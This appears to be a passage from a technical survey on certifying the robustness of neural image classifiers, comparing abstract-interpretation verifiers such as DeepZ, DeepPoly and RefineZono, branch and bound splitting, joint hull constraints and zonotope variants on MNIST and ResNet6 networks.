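For networks with certified training, DeepZ or DeepPoly often verifies most images in seconds. On the DiffAI networks, RefineZono took minutes longer than DeepPoly and verified at most two percentage points more of the images. But networks trained with mixed losses usually need branch and bound.

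Solver refinement combined with joint hulls is hard to improve on for ordinary networks with up to a few thousand neurons and about a minute of computing time per image. ERAN's results on MNIST ConvSmall show this, and a splitting verifier adds little there. When there are only a few inputs, splitting works so well that the choice of shape hardly matters.

On larger networks without certified training, the best method depends on the time limit. With about ten seconds per image on ResNet6-A, joint constraints without splitting work best in MN-BaB's tests, certifying nine more images than the 30 certified with single-neuron bounds. With several minutes per image, splitting adds more, and joint constraints are worth using alongside it. On more heavily regularised networks such as ResNet6-B, joint constraints make less difference to the number of images certified but still save time.

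Whether a richer zonotope is worth the extra computing time depends on the problem, not on the time limit. Polynomial zonotopes suit uncertain weights and smooth functions over wide ranges. Constrained zonotopes are most useful when the certifier already has inequalities to add, from a split or a joint hull, and can bound the result without solving a linear program.
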